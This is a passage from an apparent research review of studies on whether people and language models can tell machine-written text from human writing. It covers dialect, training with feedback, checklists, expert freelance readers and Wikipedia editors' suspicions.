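Wright spelled out the accent, as in "ve most funniest look'n' geezer", so a reader almost has to say the words aloud to understand them. GPT-4 relied mainly on London vocabulary, such as "bloke" and "knickers in a twist". It dropped *h*'s inconsistently, writing "'aving" but also "hopping", and garbled the passenger's felt hat into "feels 'at". The table shows how often readers chose GPT-4's version, alongside the results for West Indian English.

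| Style and readers | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Change from correct to swapped (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockney, people | 63.3% | 48.4% | 60.0% | 11.6 |
| Cockney, models | 59.0% | 23.1% | 89.7% | 66.7 |
| West Indian, people | 69.7% | 53.3% | 83.9% | 30.5 |
| West Indian, models | 89.7% | 64.1% | 92.3% | 28.2 |

Swapping the labels on the two Cockney texts moved the models' choices by 66.7 percentage points, among the largest effects in the experiment. It moved people's choices by 11.6 points, which Haverals and Martin take as a sign that people resist changing their idea of an authentic dialect. This is weak evidence because the groups were small. With correct labels, 15 of 31 people chose GPT-4's text, and with swapped labels 18 of 30 did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

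The West Indian texts also count against this explanation, because there the labels moved people slightly more than the models. For rhyming slang, the labels moved people by 28.9 points. The averages over all 30 styles are much more reliable, and they show that both groups favored texts labeled as human-written, by 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models.

The models also had to explain their choices. With correct labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Wright's text with a "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". With the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 described the same text as "nearly incomprehensible" and Qwen 2.5 72B called it "caricatured". Haverals and Martin acknowledge that the models may have made up these justifications after choosing, and the people in the experiment gave no reasons. But the explanations show how a reader can treat the same heavy respelling, one of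 several conventions for writing Cockney, as faithful or as overdone.

A judge who concludes that a person wrote a text because its dialect sounds authentic risks arguing in a circle, since it may sound authentic partly because she already believes the author is human. Haverals and Martin did not ask anyone to guess the author, so they can't show that a suspicion has the same effect as a label, though it probably has some effect. Human authorship doesn't guarantee an authentic dialect either. Wright's Cockney, for example, was a literary exercise translated from a Frenchman's work.

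### Judges who speak the dialect

None of these studies compares judges who speak a dialect with judges who don't. Sandoval and colleagues recruited only Black Americans familiar with African American English. Haverals and Martin report their readers' age, education and reading habits, but not their dialects.

Speakers of a dialect should have an advantage when a model makes mistakes, such as mixing Moroccan with Gulf Arabic or using *be* for something that happened once. That advantage may be much smaller when the model gets the grammar right. Colloquial Finnish misled Finnish judges about who was human, even though they had spoken it all their lives.

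Sandoval and colleagues' passages would suit a direct test of whether people who speak the dialect are better at telling human writing from machine writing. A researcher could show the passages, unlabeled, to Americans who speak it and Americans who don't, and ask both groups whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The human and machine passages would need similar amounts of dialect, or both groups might judge by the amount alone. If speakers did better, the likely reason would be their knowledge of the dialect. If both groups made the same mistakes, they were probably relying on a popular idea of how Black Americans talk, which a model can learn as easily as people can.

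## Instructions, examples and feedback as training

Judges in the studies so far mostly relied on what they already believed about machine writing, and those beliefs often misled them. Researchers have tried to correct this by advising judges about cues, showing them labeled examples, and telling them the answer after each guess. Advice has barely helped, and a few examples have helped only a little. Telling judges the answers clearly helped in a Czech experiment, but not with the English profiles that Jakesch and colleagues used.

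### Three short lessons

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each judge read five English passages of a little over 100 words. Depending on the judge's group, these were stories beginning "Once upon a time", local news articles or recipes. People had written about half of the passages. GPT-2 or the original GPT-3, both base models, had written the rest after being given three human texts of the same kind as a guide.

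Without training, the 390 judges who saw GPT-2's texts were right 57.9% of the time, and the 390 who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this result is now mostly of historical interest, but the judges' reasons are familiar. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group, 45 concerned spelling, grammar or punctuation and 24 concerned style or tone. Judges cited formality and spelling errors as evidence of both human and machine authorship. One wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer", while another attributed the phrase "fried anyone to a crisp" to a person because a machine "is more proper".

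The researchers then gave 1,170 new judges the GPT-3 task, with one of three lessons at the start.

Some judges read short advice to look for repetition and factual errors, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. They also read that AI systems "can generally mimic style fairly well", so a passage in the expected style might still come from a machine. The advice came partly from a pilot study, in which the most accurate judges noticed repetition and seldom mentioned style.

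Other judges practiced on three passages. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a brief explanation, for example that a story repeated itself and didn't develop. A third group saw each of these passages beside another with the same opening. A person had written one and a machine the other, and the judges had to pick the machine's. They got the same explanations.

| Lesson | All texts | Machine texts | Human texts |
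|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 64% |
| Advice | 52% | 39% | 65% |
| Explained examples | 55% | 50% | 61% |
| Explained pairs | 53% | 50% | 56% |

(The figures for machine texts are averages over stories, news and recipes. For explained pairs, for example, the three figures were 57%, 48% and 46%. Those for human texts follow from the other two columns if half the passages were human, so they may be off by a point or two.)

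Only the explained examples improved accuracy significantly compared with no lesson, and only when the results for all three kinds of text were combined. With these examples, accuracy rose by 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples helped most with stories because they overcame a belief that machines cannot be creative.

The last two columns show that judges who practiced on pairs caught many more machine texts than untrained judges, but also mistook more human texts for machine texts. Much of what they had learned was to be suspicious. Judges who practiced on single examples caught about as many machine texts and made fewer of these mistakes. These differences don't show up in overall accuracy.

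Explained examples also made judges overconfident. They called about 65% of their verdicts definite, up from 50% without a lesson, although their accuracy rose by only five points. Their reasons improved, but this did not lead to many more correct verdicts. Half of the reasons concerned what a passage said, up from a quarter, and fewer concerned its form.

The advice not to trust style took the least effort of the lessons and was the easiest to skip. It may also have been correct but not very useful, because a judge who stops trusting style needs something else to go on, and repetition can be hard to spot in a passage of 100 words. Clark and colleagues also tried a more demanding lesson, in which judges rewrote machine texts to sound more human, but fewer than 30% of the judges finished it.

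The 55% accuracy reflects what people learned from three practice passages by a model from 2020. People still cite it as a limit. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, gives it as the accuracy that training can reach. Judges given more practice had already done better in a 2020 experiment by Ippolito and others, which Clark and colleagues themselves cite. Those judges detected GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time.

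### Seventeen pairs, with and without answers

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave their judges feedback but no advice or explanations. In February and March 2025, 254 native Czech speakers, aged 24 on average, each compared 17 pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. One randomly assigned group saw the right answer after every pair, and the other saw only its overall results at the end.

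The human passages came from Koditex, a collection of Czech texts that includes fiction, blogs and recorded speech. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each of 672 texts and told it to continue in the same language, manner and style, whether the text was a scientific article or a conversation. Judges saw about 100 words of the model's continuation beside about 100 words of the original, so the two passages had roughly the same subject.

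Judges who saw the answers were right 65.1% of the time, while the other judges were right 55.4% of the time. Because the judges compared pairs, these figures apply equally to human and machine texts, and the judges could not have raised them by being more suspicious.

For judges with feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each further pair and more than doubled over the session. Their 65.1% average includes the early pairs, so they were probably doing better than that by the end. Judges without feedback did not improve.

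A few people in the group without feedback were wrong more often than guessing would explain. They had probably noticed a real difference between the passages but matched it to the wrong kind of writer, like the Finnish judges who trusted spoken Finnish. Nobody in the feedback group did this, presumably because a few wrong answers in a row led them to drop a bad rule.

### What Czech readers expected from a machine

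The researchers also wanted to know how register affected the verdicts. They used multidimensional analysis, a method developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. An analyst counts many grammatical features in a large set of texts and groups those that tend to rise and fall together. Each group becomes a scale on which any text can be scored. Earlier work on Czech had reduced 121 features to eight scales. One runs from static prose, with many nouns, to dynamic prose, with many verbs, and another from prepared language, such as official documents, to spontaneous language, such as dialogue.

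Milička and colleagues compared the two passages in each pair on all eight scales and checked whether the differences predicted a correct answer. This reveals what judges believe without asking them. For example, a judge who expects machines to write static prose will get a pair right when GPT-4o continues a diary entry with more nouns and fewer verbs than the diarist used, but wrong when it uses more verbs.

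The table shows how much the odds of a correct answer rose with each one-point difference on a scale.

| GPT-4o's passage was more... | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.35 | 1.09 (no clear effect) |
| Prepared | 1.40 | 1.32 (no clear effect) |
| Cohesive | 1.10 | 1.07 (no clear effect) |
| Varied in its topics | 1.13 | 1.04 (no clear effect) |

Judges without feedback evidently expected a machine to write static, prepared and cohesive prose that covered several topics. They did well when GPT-4o's passage fitted that description and badly when it was livelier or more spontaneous than the human one. Their odds of being right fell by 28% for each point by which GPT-4o's passage was more spontaneous than the human one.

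Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback taught people to stop treating these features as decisive. Their estimates support this best for static prose, where the effect nearly vanished, though that drop could be due to chance. The estimates hardly support it for spontaneity, where the effect was almost as large with feedback as without it and narrowly missed statistical significance. Spontaneity is also the scale closest to casual style, so the judges may have finished the experiment still inclined to think that casual Czech came from a person.

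With feedback, only one of the eight scales had a significant effect. Judges did slightly better when GPT-4o wrote in general terms and the person wrote about particular things. With eight scales tested, one weak result could easily be due to chance.

Neither group did significantly better on pairs of passages that differed more in overall style, though the researchers had expected those pairs to be easier.

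### Easy reading as a misleading sign

Judges in both groups found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one. A judge who always picked the passage they found harder to read as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the average of either group.

Feedback weakened this mistaken belief. Without it, judges' odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when they found the human passage easier as when they found GPT-4o's easier. With it, the ratio was 3.4. Combined with each group's average accuracy, these ratios imply roughly the following:

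| Passage the judge found easier | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The human one | 85% right | 82% right |
| GPT-4o's | 43% right | 58% right |

These percentages are approximate because the ratios come from a statistical model that also adjusts for register and personal characteristics. Still, nearly all the benefit of feedback appears to have come from pairs in which GPT-4o's passage was the easier one. Untrained judges did worse than chance on those pairs.

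What else the judges learned is unknown. The researchers deliberately left them to find their own cues, consciously or not, and a person can get better at such a task without being able to say how. Their skill would therefore be hard to turn into tips for others.

### Confident and wrong

Judges also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The average was about the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3). But among judges without feedback, answers had 13% lower odds of being right for each additional point of confidence, and when these judges were completely confident, they were right less than half the time. This is probably because people feel most certain when a passage closely fits their idea of how a machine or a person writes. If that idea is wrong, they are most certain about the passages they are most likely to misjudge.

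The most confident answers were much more accurate in the feedback group than in the other group. Feedback removed the pattern in which more confident answers were wrong more often. Accuracy rose with confidence in the feedback group, but the rise was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that confidence had become a good guide.

Age, gender, education and how often people used language models made no clear difference in either group. However, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that some heavy users are accurate without any training. In the group without feedback, people who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically correct text did better, with odds about 26% higher for each point on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's Czech was largely correct, so anyone who expected mistakes from it started at a disadvantage.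 This is only a correlation, and the researchers asked about nine attitudes, but a sentence of advice could change this belief.

### Why feedback failed with profiles

Feedback after every verdict made almost no difference for the judges who read freelancers' profiles. That experiment differed from the Czech one in many ways, and no researcher has yet varied these differences one at a time, so nobody can say for certain why feedback worked only in the Czech one.

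The Czech judges compared pairs, which makes the task easier, while the profile judges saw one text at a time. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgments, a text gives the judge an impression of how human it seems, with some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the judge has no bias, then

accuracy with single texts = Φ(*d*/2) and accuracy with pairs = Φ(*d*/√2),

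where *d* measures how well she can tell the two kinds of text apart and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 65.1% with pairs then corresponds to about 61% with single texts, and 55.4% to about 54%. So the Czech feedback would still have been worth about seven points with single texts. Jakesch and colleagues collected about 6,000 verdicts in each group and would easily have detected a gain of that size. The format can therefore explain why the Czech scores were higher, but not by itself why the profile judges gained nothing.

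Pairs might also make learning easier, since each answer labels two texts on the same subject and lets the learner see how they differ, but this is untested. Clark and colleagues found that a lesson with pairs worked no better than one with single examples, but it had only three pairs, and the judges then had to apply it to single texts.

The Czech judges also had more practice, with 17 pairs compared with 12 profiles for the profile judges. That difference looks too small to explain the result. If the profile judges had started at 50% and learned at the Czech judges' rate, they would have averaged about 55%, even after allowing for the format.

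Longer practice has also had mixed results in other studies. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people's accuracy on news texts rose over the first 15 to 20 judgments but fell after about 30, when they began to answer "fake" more often. Overall, they could not tell human texts from machine ones. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected more than 9,000 verdicts from 214 people and found a learning effect of only 0.1% to 0.2%, which they call practically negligible.

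The difference between the models seems a more likely explanation. Feedback can only teach judges about differences they can notice. GPT-3 was specially trained on the site's real profiles, and even the best clues that Jakesch and colleagues found were weak. GPT-4o had no such training for the Czech texts, and its readable prose was a broad clue. Judges who learned to distrust text that was easy to read could improve quickly, but no comparably useful clue is known for the profiles.

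Using Czech may have contributed. It makes up less than 1% of most models' training text, and models have matched human style better in English than in Czech. An English group would help to show how much this matters, but the study has none.

The judges may also have differed in effort. Those who read dating and freelance profiles spent a median of 14 seconds on each one. Many of the Czech judges had volunteered for language experiments or were earning course credit, and the researchers excluded 33 people who failed attention checks. But the profile judges did not improve when offered money for accuracy, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

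### Giving judges a list of signs

Park and Han (2026), in *From Intuition to Calibrated Judgment*, combined feedback with a checklist to train three university students of Korean language and literature to recognize machine-written school essays. The students first judged 30 essays by intuition. Then they saw the answers and helped write a detailed scoring guide, based on their mistakes and on South Korea's national standards for argumentative writing. They used the guide to judge 30 new essays, saw those answers too, and then judged ten more without it.

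Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, had written most of the essays. The table shows the majority verdict of the three students.

| Stage | Human essays right | Machine essays right | All essays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | 6 of 6 | 12 of 24 | 60% |
| With the guide | 5 of 6 | 22 of 24 | 90% |
| Afterward, from memory | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The students' accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, but a judge who called every essay machine-written would have scored 80% in all three stages. If human and machine essays count equally, the students' rise was smaller, from 75% to 87.5%, but still a good result.

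Park and Han argue that the students did not simply become more suspicious, because after the first round of training they mistook only one human essay for machine writing. But there were only six human essays, so one mistake raises the error rate on them by 17 percentage points. The researchers hid the proportion of machine essays in each stage, but the students had just learned that 24 of the first 30 were machine-written and could have expected mostly machine essays again. A fairer test would need many more human essays.

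The signs in the guide were much more specific than "formal" or "casual". The students looked at word spacing, which Korean writers often vary, and at optional commas. They looked for wording that read like a translation from English, such as pronouns that Korean would usually omit and noun phrases loaded with modifiers. They also checked whether the register stayed unnaturally constant, and whether an essay supposedly by a young child had an adult's vocabulary and arguments. Recognizing these signs requires knowing Korean well and knowing what a Korean child of a certain age would write.

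Park and Han think the students first failed because they took polished prose for human writing. This fits the mistakes, since all 12 were machine essays judged to be human, but it fits less well with the reasons students gave. From the start, they named rigid structure and very regular punctuation as signs of a machine, and small errors as signs of a person. They may have had roughly the right ideas without knowing how much regularity suggested a machine. Park and Han also noticed that students sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, which the guide made less common.

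We can't tell which part of the training helped, because the students got answers, discussed their mistakes, wrote the guide and had to justify every score, and no comparison group got only some of this. Results from three language specialists are also weak evidence about ordinary readers. On the first 30 essays, one of them was already right 80% of the time, while the others scored 50% and 47%. Two language models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash, each got 29 of those essays right without this training.

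Just giving people a list seems to do much less. In the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, 214 judges saw 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by people, and could choose from a list of descriptors to explain each verdict. They were right about 59% of the time, and using the descriptors had very little effect on accuracy. Judges who chose monotony or a lack of coherence as a reason tended to call the text machine-written. But the list was only an optional way to record reasons, so the results don't show how judges would do if someone taught them which signs to trust.

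### No test of a warning about slang

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested whether it helps to warn judges that machines can write convincing slang or dialect. The closest is still the sentence about style in the advice that Clark and colleagues gave in 2021. That sentence did not mention slang, and the advice as a whole raised accuracy on machine texts by only about three points and barely changed accuracy on human texts. A warning might help more now, because modern models have fewer of the other faults that judges could have noticed in GPT-3. It might also help less, because many people have since learned that a chatbot will write in any style on request.

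Tabach tested a warning on writers rather than judges, showing some people a notice about AI detection before they wrote essays with a chatbot's help. Judges then compared essays by warned and unwarned writers, and picked the warned writer's essay as the human one in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach had predicted this, expecting warned writers to edit more carefully. The result is statistically significant if the comparisons are treated as independent. But they all involve the same few dozen essays, so two or three unusually convincing writers could have produced much of the difference.

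The Finnish Turing test gives some idea of what a warning to judges could achieve. Judges who relied on spoken Finnish were right in only 2 of 17 decided verdicts. If a warning had persuaded them to ignore spoken Finnish and guess, they would have been right in 8 or 9. They would have needed another clue to do reliably better.

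## Readers who already know how models write

Some people can recognize machine prose without training or feedback. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five freelancers judge 300 articles, half written by people and half by models from 2024. The majority verdict was right for 299 articles.

The human articles were nonfiction for general readers, averaged a little over 700 words and came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and *Reader's Digest*. For each one, a model received the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length and wrote its own article. Readers saw the articles one at a time, without titles, and didn't know that they came in pairs. They gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation for each article, and weren't told which verdicts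 were wrong.

### How the five were chosen

Russell and colleagues first asked five freelancers from Upwork to judge whether 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, were written by a person or a machine. Four of the freelancers either never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. These four caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. The fifth, who edited model-written text every day, got 58 of the 60 right.

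The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten who wrote or edited professionally, often used language models and had edited the models' output. Each began with five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the 60 articles. Four of those five reached the required score of 90%.

Some readers have this skill, but the paper's full title, which calls frequent users "accurate and robust detectors", is too sweeping, because six of the ten did not qualify. Five of those six left after only five hard articles, so their ability is unknown. Counting the original top performer, five of the eleven people with the right experience qualified, compared with none of the four without it. If experience made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that all five came from the experienced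 group.

The selection also inflates the scores on the first 60 articles, since four of the readers needed 90% on them to be included. The other four batches of 60 are a fairer test.

| Who wrote the machine articles | Machine articles caught, average reader | Human articles wrongly flagged, average reader | Majority verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 60 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 60 of 60 |
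| GPT-4o, then reworded | 94.7% | 4.0% | 60 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 59 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 74.0% | 7.3% | 60 of 60 |

Over all 300 articles, three of the readers were right 95% or 96% of the time, one 88% and one 79%. The majority vote was right more often than any single reader because the readers seldom made the same mistake. If five readers were each right 91% of the time, the group's average, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Voting would not have helped the Finnish judges who trusted spoken Finnish, since nearly all of them made the same mistake.

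Rewording the articles to disguise them did not fool these readers, who mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for reworded articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The articles that o1-pro wrote to sound human were harder to identify. Readers gave the lowest confidence rating to 15% of their verdicts on that batch, and one reader became suspicious enough to flag 7 of the 30 human articles as machine-written. But four of the five readers still identified at least 87% of the machine articles.

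### What they noticed

Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 1,500 explanations into categories, and an explanation could belong to more than one. The figures include explanations of wrong verdicts, so they measure how often readers cited a cue, not how reliable the cue was.

| Cue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant" |
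| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only... but also", or examples always in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes at all |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, unsurprising writing |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Experts who all talk the same way |
| Formality | 12.3% | No slang, contractions or filler words |

The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary and grammar but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy or rare word as a sign of a machine, while the experienced readers knew which words models overused. The inexperienced readers also attributed run-on sentences to machines, much as the people judging online profiles had done with grammatical faults. The experienced readers knew that people write more run-on sentences than models do. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against the experienced readers' 4.4.

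One experienced reader noticed that models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, and at least one of those names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Others pointed out that journalists write "says" over and over, while models tend to write "notes" or "explains".

### One reader's trouble with slang

Most of the five readers treated colloquial language as one clue among many. One correctly judged an article to be human-written partly because it contained filler words, such as "just" and "really", and "Colloquial language like 'sucked'." This was a reasonable inference for a magazine article in 2024, because models rarely wrote journalism that way unless told to.

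One of the five readers, a British copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, caught 28 of the 30 reworded GPT-4o articles but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro. The copyeditor looked mainly for signs of a human writer and counted slang, contractions and words like "actually" among them, which was a poor inference for o1-pro's articles. Two-thirds of the copyeditor's explanations for this batch mentioned formality. The copyeditor caught none of the articles o1-pro wrote to sound human, and couldn't learn of these mistakes without feedback.

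The copyeditor used the same rule as the Finnish judges and made the mistake despite years of editing and daily use of ChatGPT. The change of model hardly affected the other four, probably because they gave more weight to signs of a machine, such as three experts who sound the same and a cheerful summary at the end, than to contractions.

Relying on signs of machine writing can also fail. The one article that fooled the majority, also by o1-pro, was about a possible hidden planet in the solar system. The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure did not find enough of the usual signs in it.

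### Ordinary readers and subject experts

Unselected readers do much worse. Judges in the TURING study by Kalashnikova and colleagues were 59% accurate, roughly 30 points below the five freelancers' average. They leaned slightly toward answering "human" and found factual, clearly structured texts easier to judge than more complex genres. Some models were also easier to recognize than others. Two automatic detectors reached 88% in the same study, so the texts contained differences that most of the judges missed.

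The freelancers' study suggests why ticking descriptors made so little difference to those judges' accuracy. Naming a feature doesn't help judges who are wrong about whether it indicates a person or a machine, as the inexperienced readers were about run-on sentences.

Visitors to a public online test have done slightly better. In Lancaster University's *Original editions*, people judge whether each of 15 positive hotel reviews was written by a human or a machine. By July 2026 they had averaged 64.8% over 7,066 attempts.

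Knowing the subject of a text does not seem to help readers much in telling whether a machine wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers recognized 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In other studies it covers, running coaches often could not tell a model's half-marathon plan from an expert's, and spine surgeons could not tell which applicants' personal statements a machine had written. The coaches and surgeons knew what a good training plan or application should contain, but a model can supply that content too.

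*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Czech feedback study, describes an experiment with essays by learners of English. Experienced teachers did slightly better than new ones on good essays but could not classify weak ones, apparently because they did not expect a machine to write badly on purpose.

### Does using a chatbot teach people to recognize its writing?

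Liam Dugan, who studies machine-generated text at the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY that the best detectors seem to be people who "frequently use AI models and have lots of experience detecting generated text". The language technology specialists who scored 87.6% in Wang and colleagues' study fit that description.

But frequent use did not predict accuracy in either the Czech experiment, where Milička and colleagues had expected it to, or the English Turing test whose transcripts Hager and colleagues later used. The studies measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

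The Czech judges rated how often they worked with AI on a scale from "never" to "every day", so a person who asks a chatbot for recipes every day would give the same answer as one who edits its articles every day. In Russell and colleagues' first group of nine, four readers did little better than guessing. One was a finance worker who used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily, but not for writing. The other three did some writing or editing for a living but had barely used models. The five good readers all worked with language and often used models for writing. Nine people are too few to be sure, but perhaps a reader needs both a habit of attending to wording and experience with a lot of machine prose.

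The length of the texts matters too. A Czech judge saw about 100 words by each writer, and a judge in the Turing test saw a few short messages. If every 100 words of an article gave a reader the same amount of independent evidence, someone who is right about 91% of the time on 700 words would be right about 69% of the time on 100 words, or 76% with a pair to compare. These estimates use the earlier formulas for comparing single texts with pairs. Length alone is not enough, since the inexperienced freelancers read the same full articles and could barely tell which ones a machine had written.

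Genre probably adds to the difference. Many of the clues the five readers used were features of complete articles, such as invented experts, tidy conclusions and repetitive headings. An extract from the middle of a diary has none of these, nor does a chat about someone's weekend. In the Turing test, the persona prompt also removed much of the default style that a heavy user would know.

Genre can also make the task easier for beginners. Before the main study, Russell and colleagues gave the first five readers stories from a Reddit writing forum and machine stories on the same themes. The inexperienced readers did better on these than on the articles, largely because the Reddit writers used abbreviations like "u" and typed in capitals. The model had no instruction to write like a Reddit user. The researchers dropped the stories because someone trying to pass off machine text as human would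 not leave such an obvious difference.

Finally, Russell and colleagues looked for the best readers they could find, while the other two studies averaged over all participants. If fewer than half of heavy users have the skill, and the question about use also covers people who never write with a model, the average may barely rise with use.

None of this shows that using chatbots makes people better at recognizing machine-written text. People who already notice wording may be more likely to become editors and correct a model's prose for a living. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to write with a chatbot for a few months and test them before and after. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also leaves open whether Amazon reviewers familiar with AI were recognizing machine-written books or wrongly accusing human authors.

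What these readers had learned also applied to models they had not used. Four of the five had no experience with Claude, and three of those four caught at least 29 of its 30 articles. The fourth, who relied more on a list of overused words learned from ChatGPT, caught 24 and wrongly flagged 9 human articles.

### Giving the readers' cues to a language model

Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to write down the signs they looked for and combined these into a guidebook. They then asked GPT-4o and o1 to judge the 300 articles with and without the guidebook. In some runs the models gave only a verdict, and in others they first described the signs in the article.

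| Judge | Caught without guide | Wrongly flagged without guide | Caught with guide | Wrongly flagged with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 71% | 7% | 76% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, description first | 42% | 2% | 78% | 10% |
| o1, verdict only | 63% | 5% | 47% | 0% |
| o1, description first | 54% | 4% | 45% | 0% |

(These are averages of the results for the five batches. Some of the overall figures printed in the paper, mainly for o1, do not match its own results by batch.)

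The guidebook made GPT-4o more likely to answer "machine" and raised its overall accuracy, from 82% to 84% when the model gave only a verdict and from 70% to 84% when it described the text first. It made o1 less likely to answer "machine". o1 stopped flagging human articles but missed more than half of the machine ones, so its accuracy fell in both cases.

The guidebook was useless for detecting the articles written to sound human. GPT-4o caught one of the 30 with it, and o1 caught none. This is not surprising, since o1-pro had used the same guidebook to write them. Yet four of the five people who had supplied its contents caught nearly all of these articles. Either they had noticed more than they wrote down, or they were better than GPT-4o and o1 at spotting what o1-pro had failed to remove.

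Models from 2026 judge far better than earlier ones without any list. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine ones. With the same plain instruction, models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52.0% and those from 2026 averaged 93.7%. The models' explanations were less impressive. They treated coherence as evidence for either kind of writer, and specific details sometimes led them to mistake machine text for human.

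In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, including Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, found a similar rise. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o averaged 55% accuracy at telling who had written the prose, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. Fable 5.2 recognized every fully human document and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones, about as well as Pangram, a commercial detector that had matched the five freelancers' majority vote in 2025. It recognized fewer (81%) of the human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, partly because some had only a few changed words.

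In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on written explanations of why texts seemed human or machine-made. It was right 95% of the time on their test, more than 20 points better than large models that had only a prompt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because the large models included GPT-5.2 and others of its generation, and Desai and colleagues also found GPT-5.2 about 20 points behind the newest models.

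There appears to be no published test of whether giving models from 2026 a list of cues still helps them. The nearest evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, who had models find their own cues by quoting and weighing specific features of a text before giving a verdict. This raised accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol improved by more than 10 points at recognizing human ideas in texts where a machine had put a person's ideas into words.

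### No retest on newer models

Nobody appears to have retested readers like the five freelancers on models from 2026. The closest test used o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, so none of the readers had seen its writing. Four of them did about as well on it as before.

The skill may last, because newer models still have recognizable habits. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. According to its explanations, GPT models hedge their claims and Gemini models use many adjectives and clichés. A person who reads a lot of such prose might notice the same things. But over half of the freelancers' explanations mentioned vocabulary, and some of the words and constructions that gave models away in 2024 have since become rarer. A reader who has kept using models may have kept up with these changes, while one who memorized the 2025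 guidebook would probably have fallen behind. Russell and colleagues published links to the five readers' Upwork profiles so that other researchers could hire them, and retesting them would require little more than a new set of articles.

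## Wikipedia editors, students and writers wrongly suspected

Outside experiments, people who suspect that a machine wrote something rarely find out whether they were right. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected the reasons people gave for such suspicions. They did not check who had written the texts, so the study does not measure how accurate the suspicions were.

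High school students and undergraduates in Vermont filled in 74 surveys about AI writing at workshops on AI between June and October 2026. Some people answered both before and after a workshop, so the surveys may come from as few as 44 people. The other reasons came from English Wikipedia, where editors can put a warning tag on a page they suspect contains machine-written text. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 11,882 of these tags, placed between October 2024 and September 2026, and 6,046 of them came with a reason. Three of the 797 editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the Wikipedia figures partly reflect those three editors' habits.

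### Contradictory reasons

Over 90% of the students said they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they disagreed about how. The table shows some of the signs people gave.

| Feature | Some people's sign of AI | Other people's sign of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "flowery language" | "very plain" |
| Sentences | "long sentences" | "a lot of short sentences" |
| Mistakes | "errors in grammar" | "lack of grammatical and syntactical errors" |
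| Manner | "overly friendly" | "very formal style of writing" |
| Involvement | "no emotion" (students) | "too enthusiastic" (editors) |

Judges in the 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues had contradicted each other similarly. Some of the Vermont students also contradicted themselves. One described AI writing as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors.

Some of these pairs are compatible. An email from a bank can be both friendly and formal, and students who use different chatbots may each be describing theirs correctly. The disagreement about mistakes is harder to reconcile. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that some students see AI as an incompetent technology that can't avoid errors, while others see it as a precise machine that doesn't make them.

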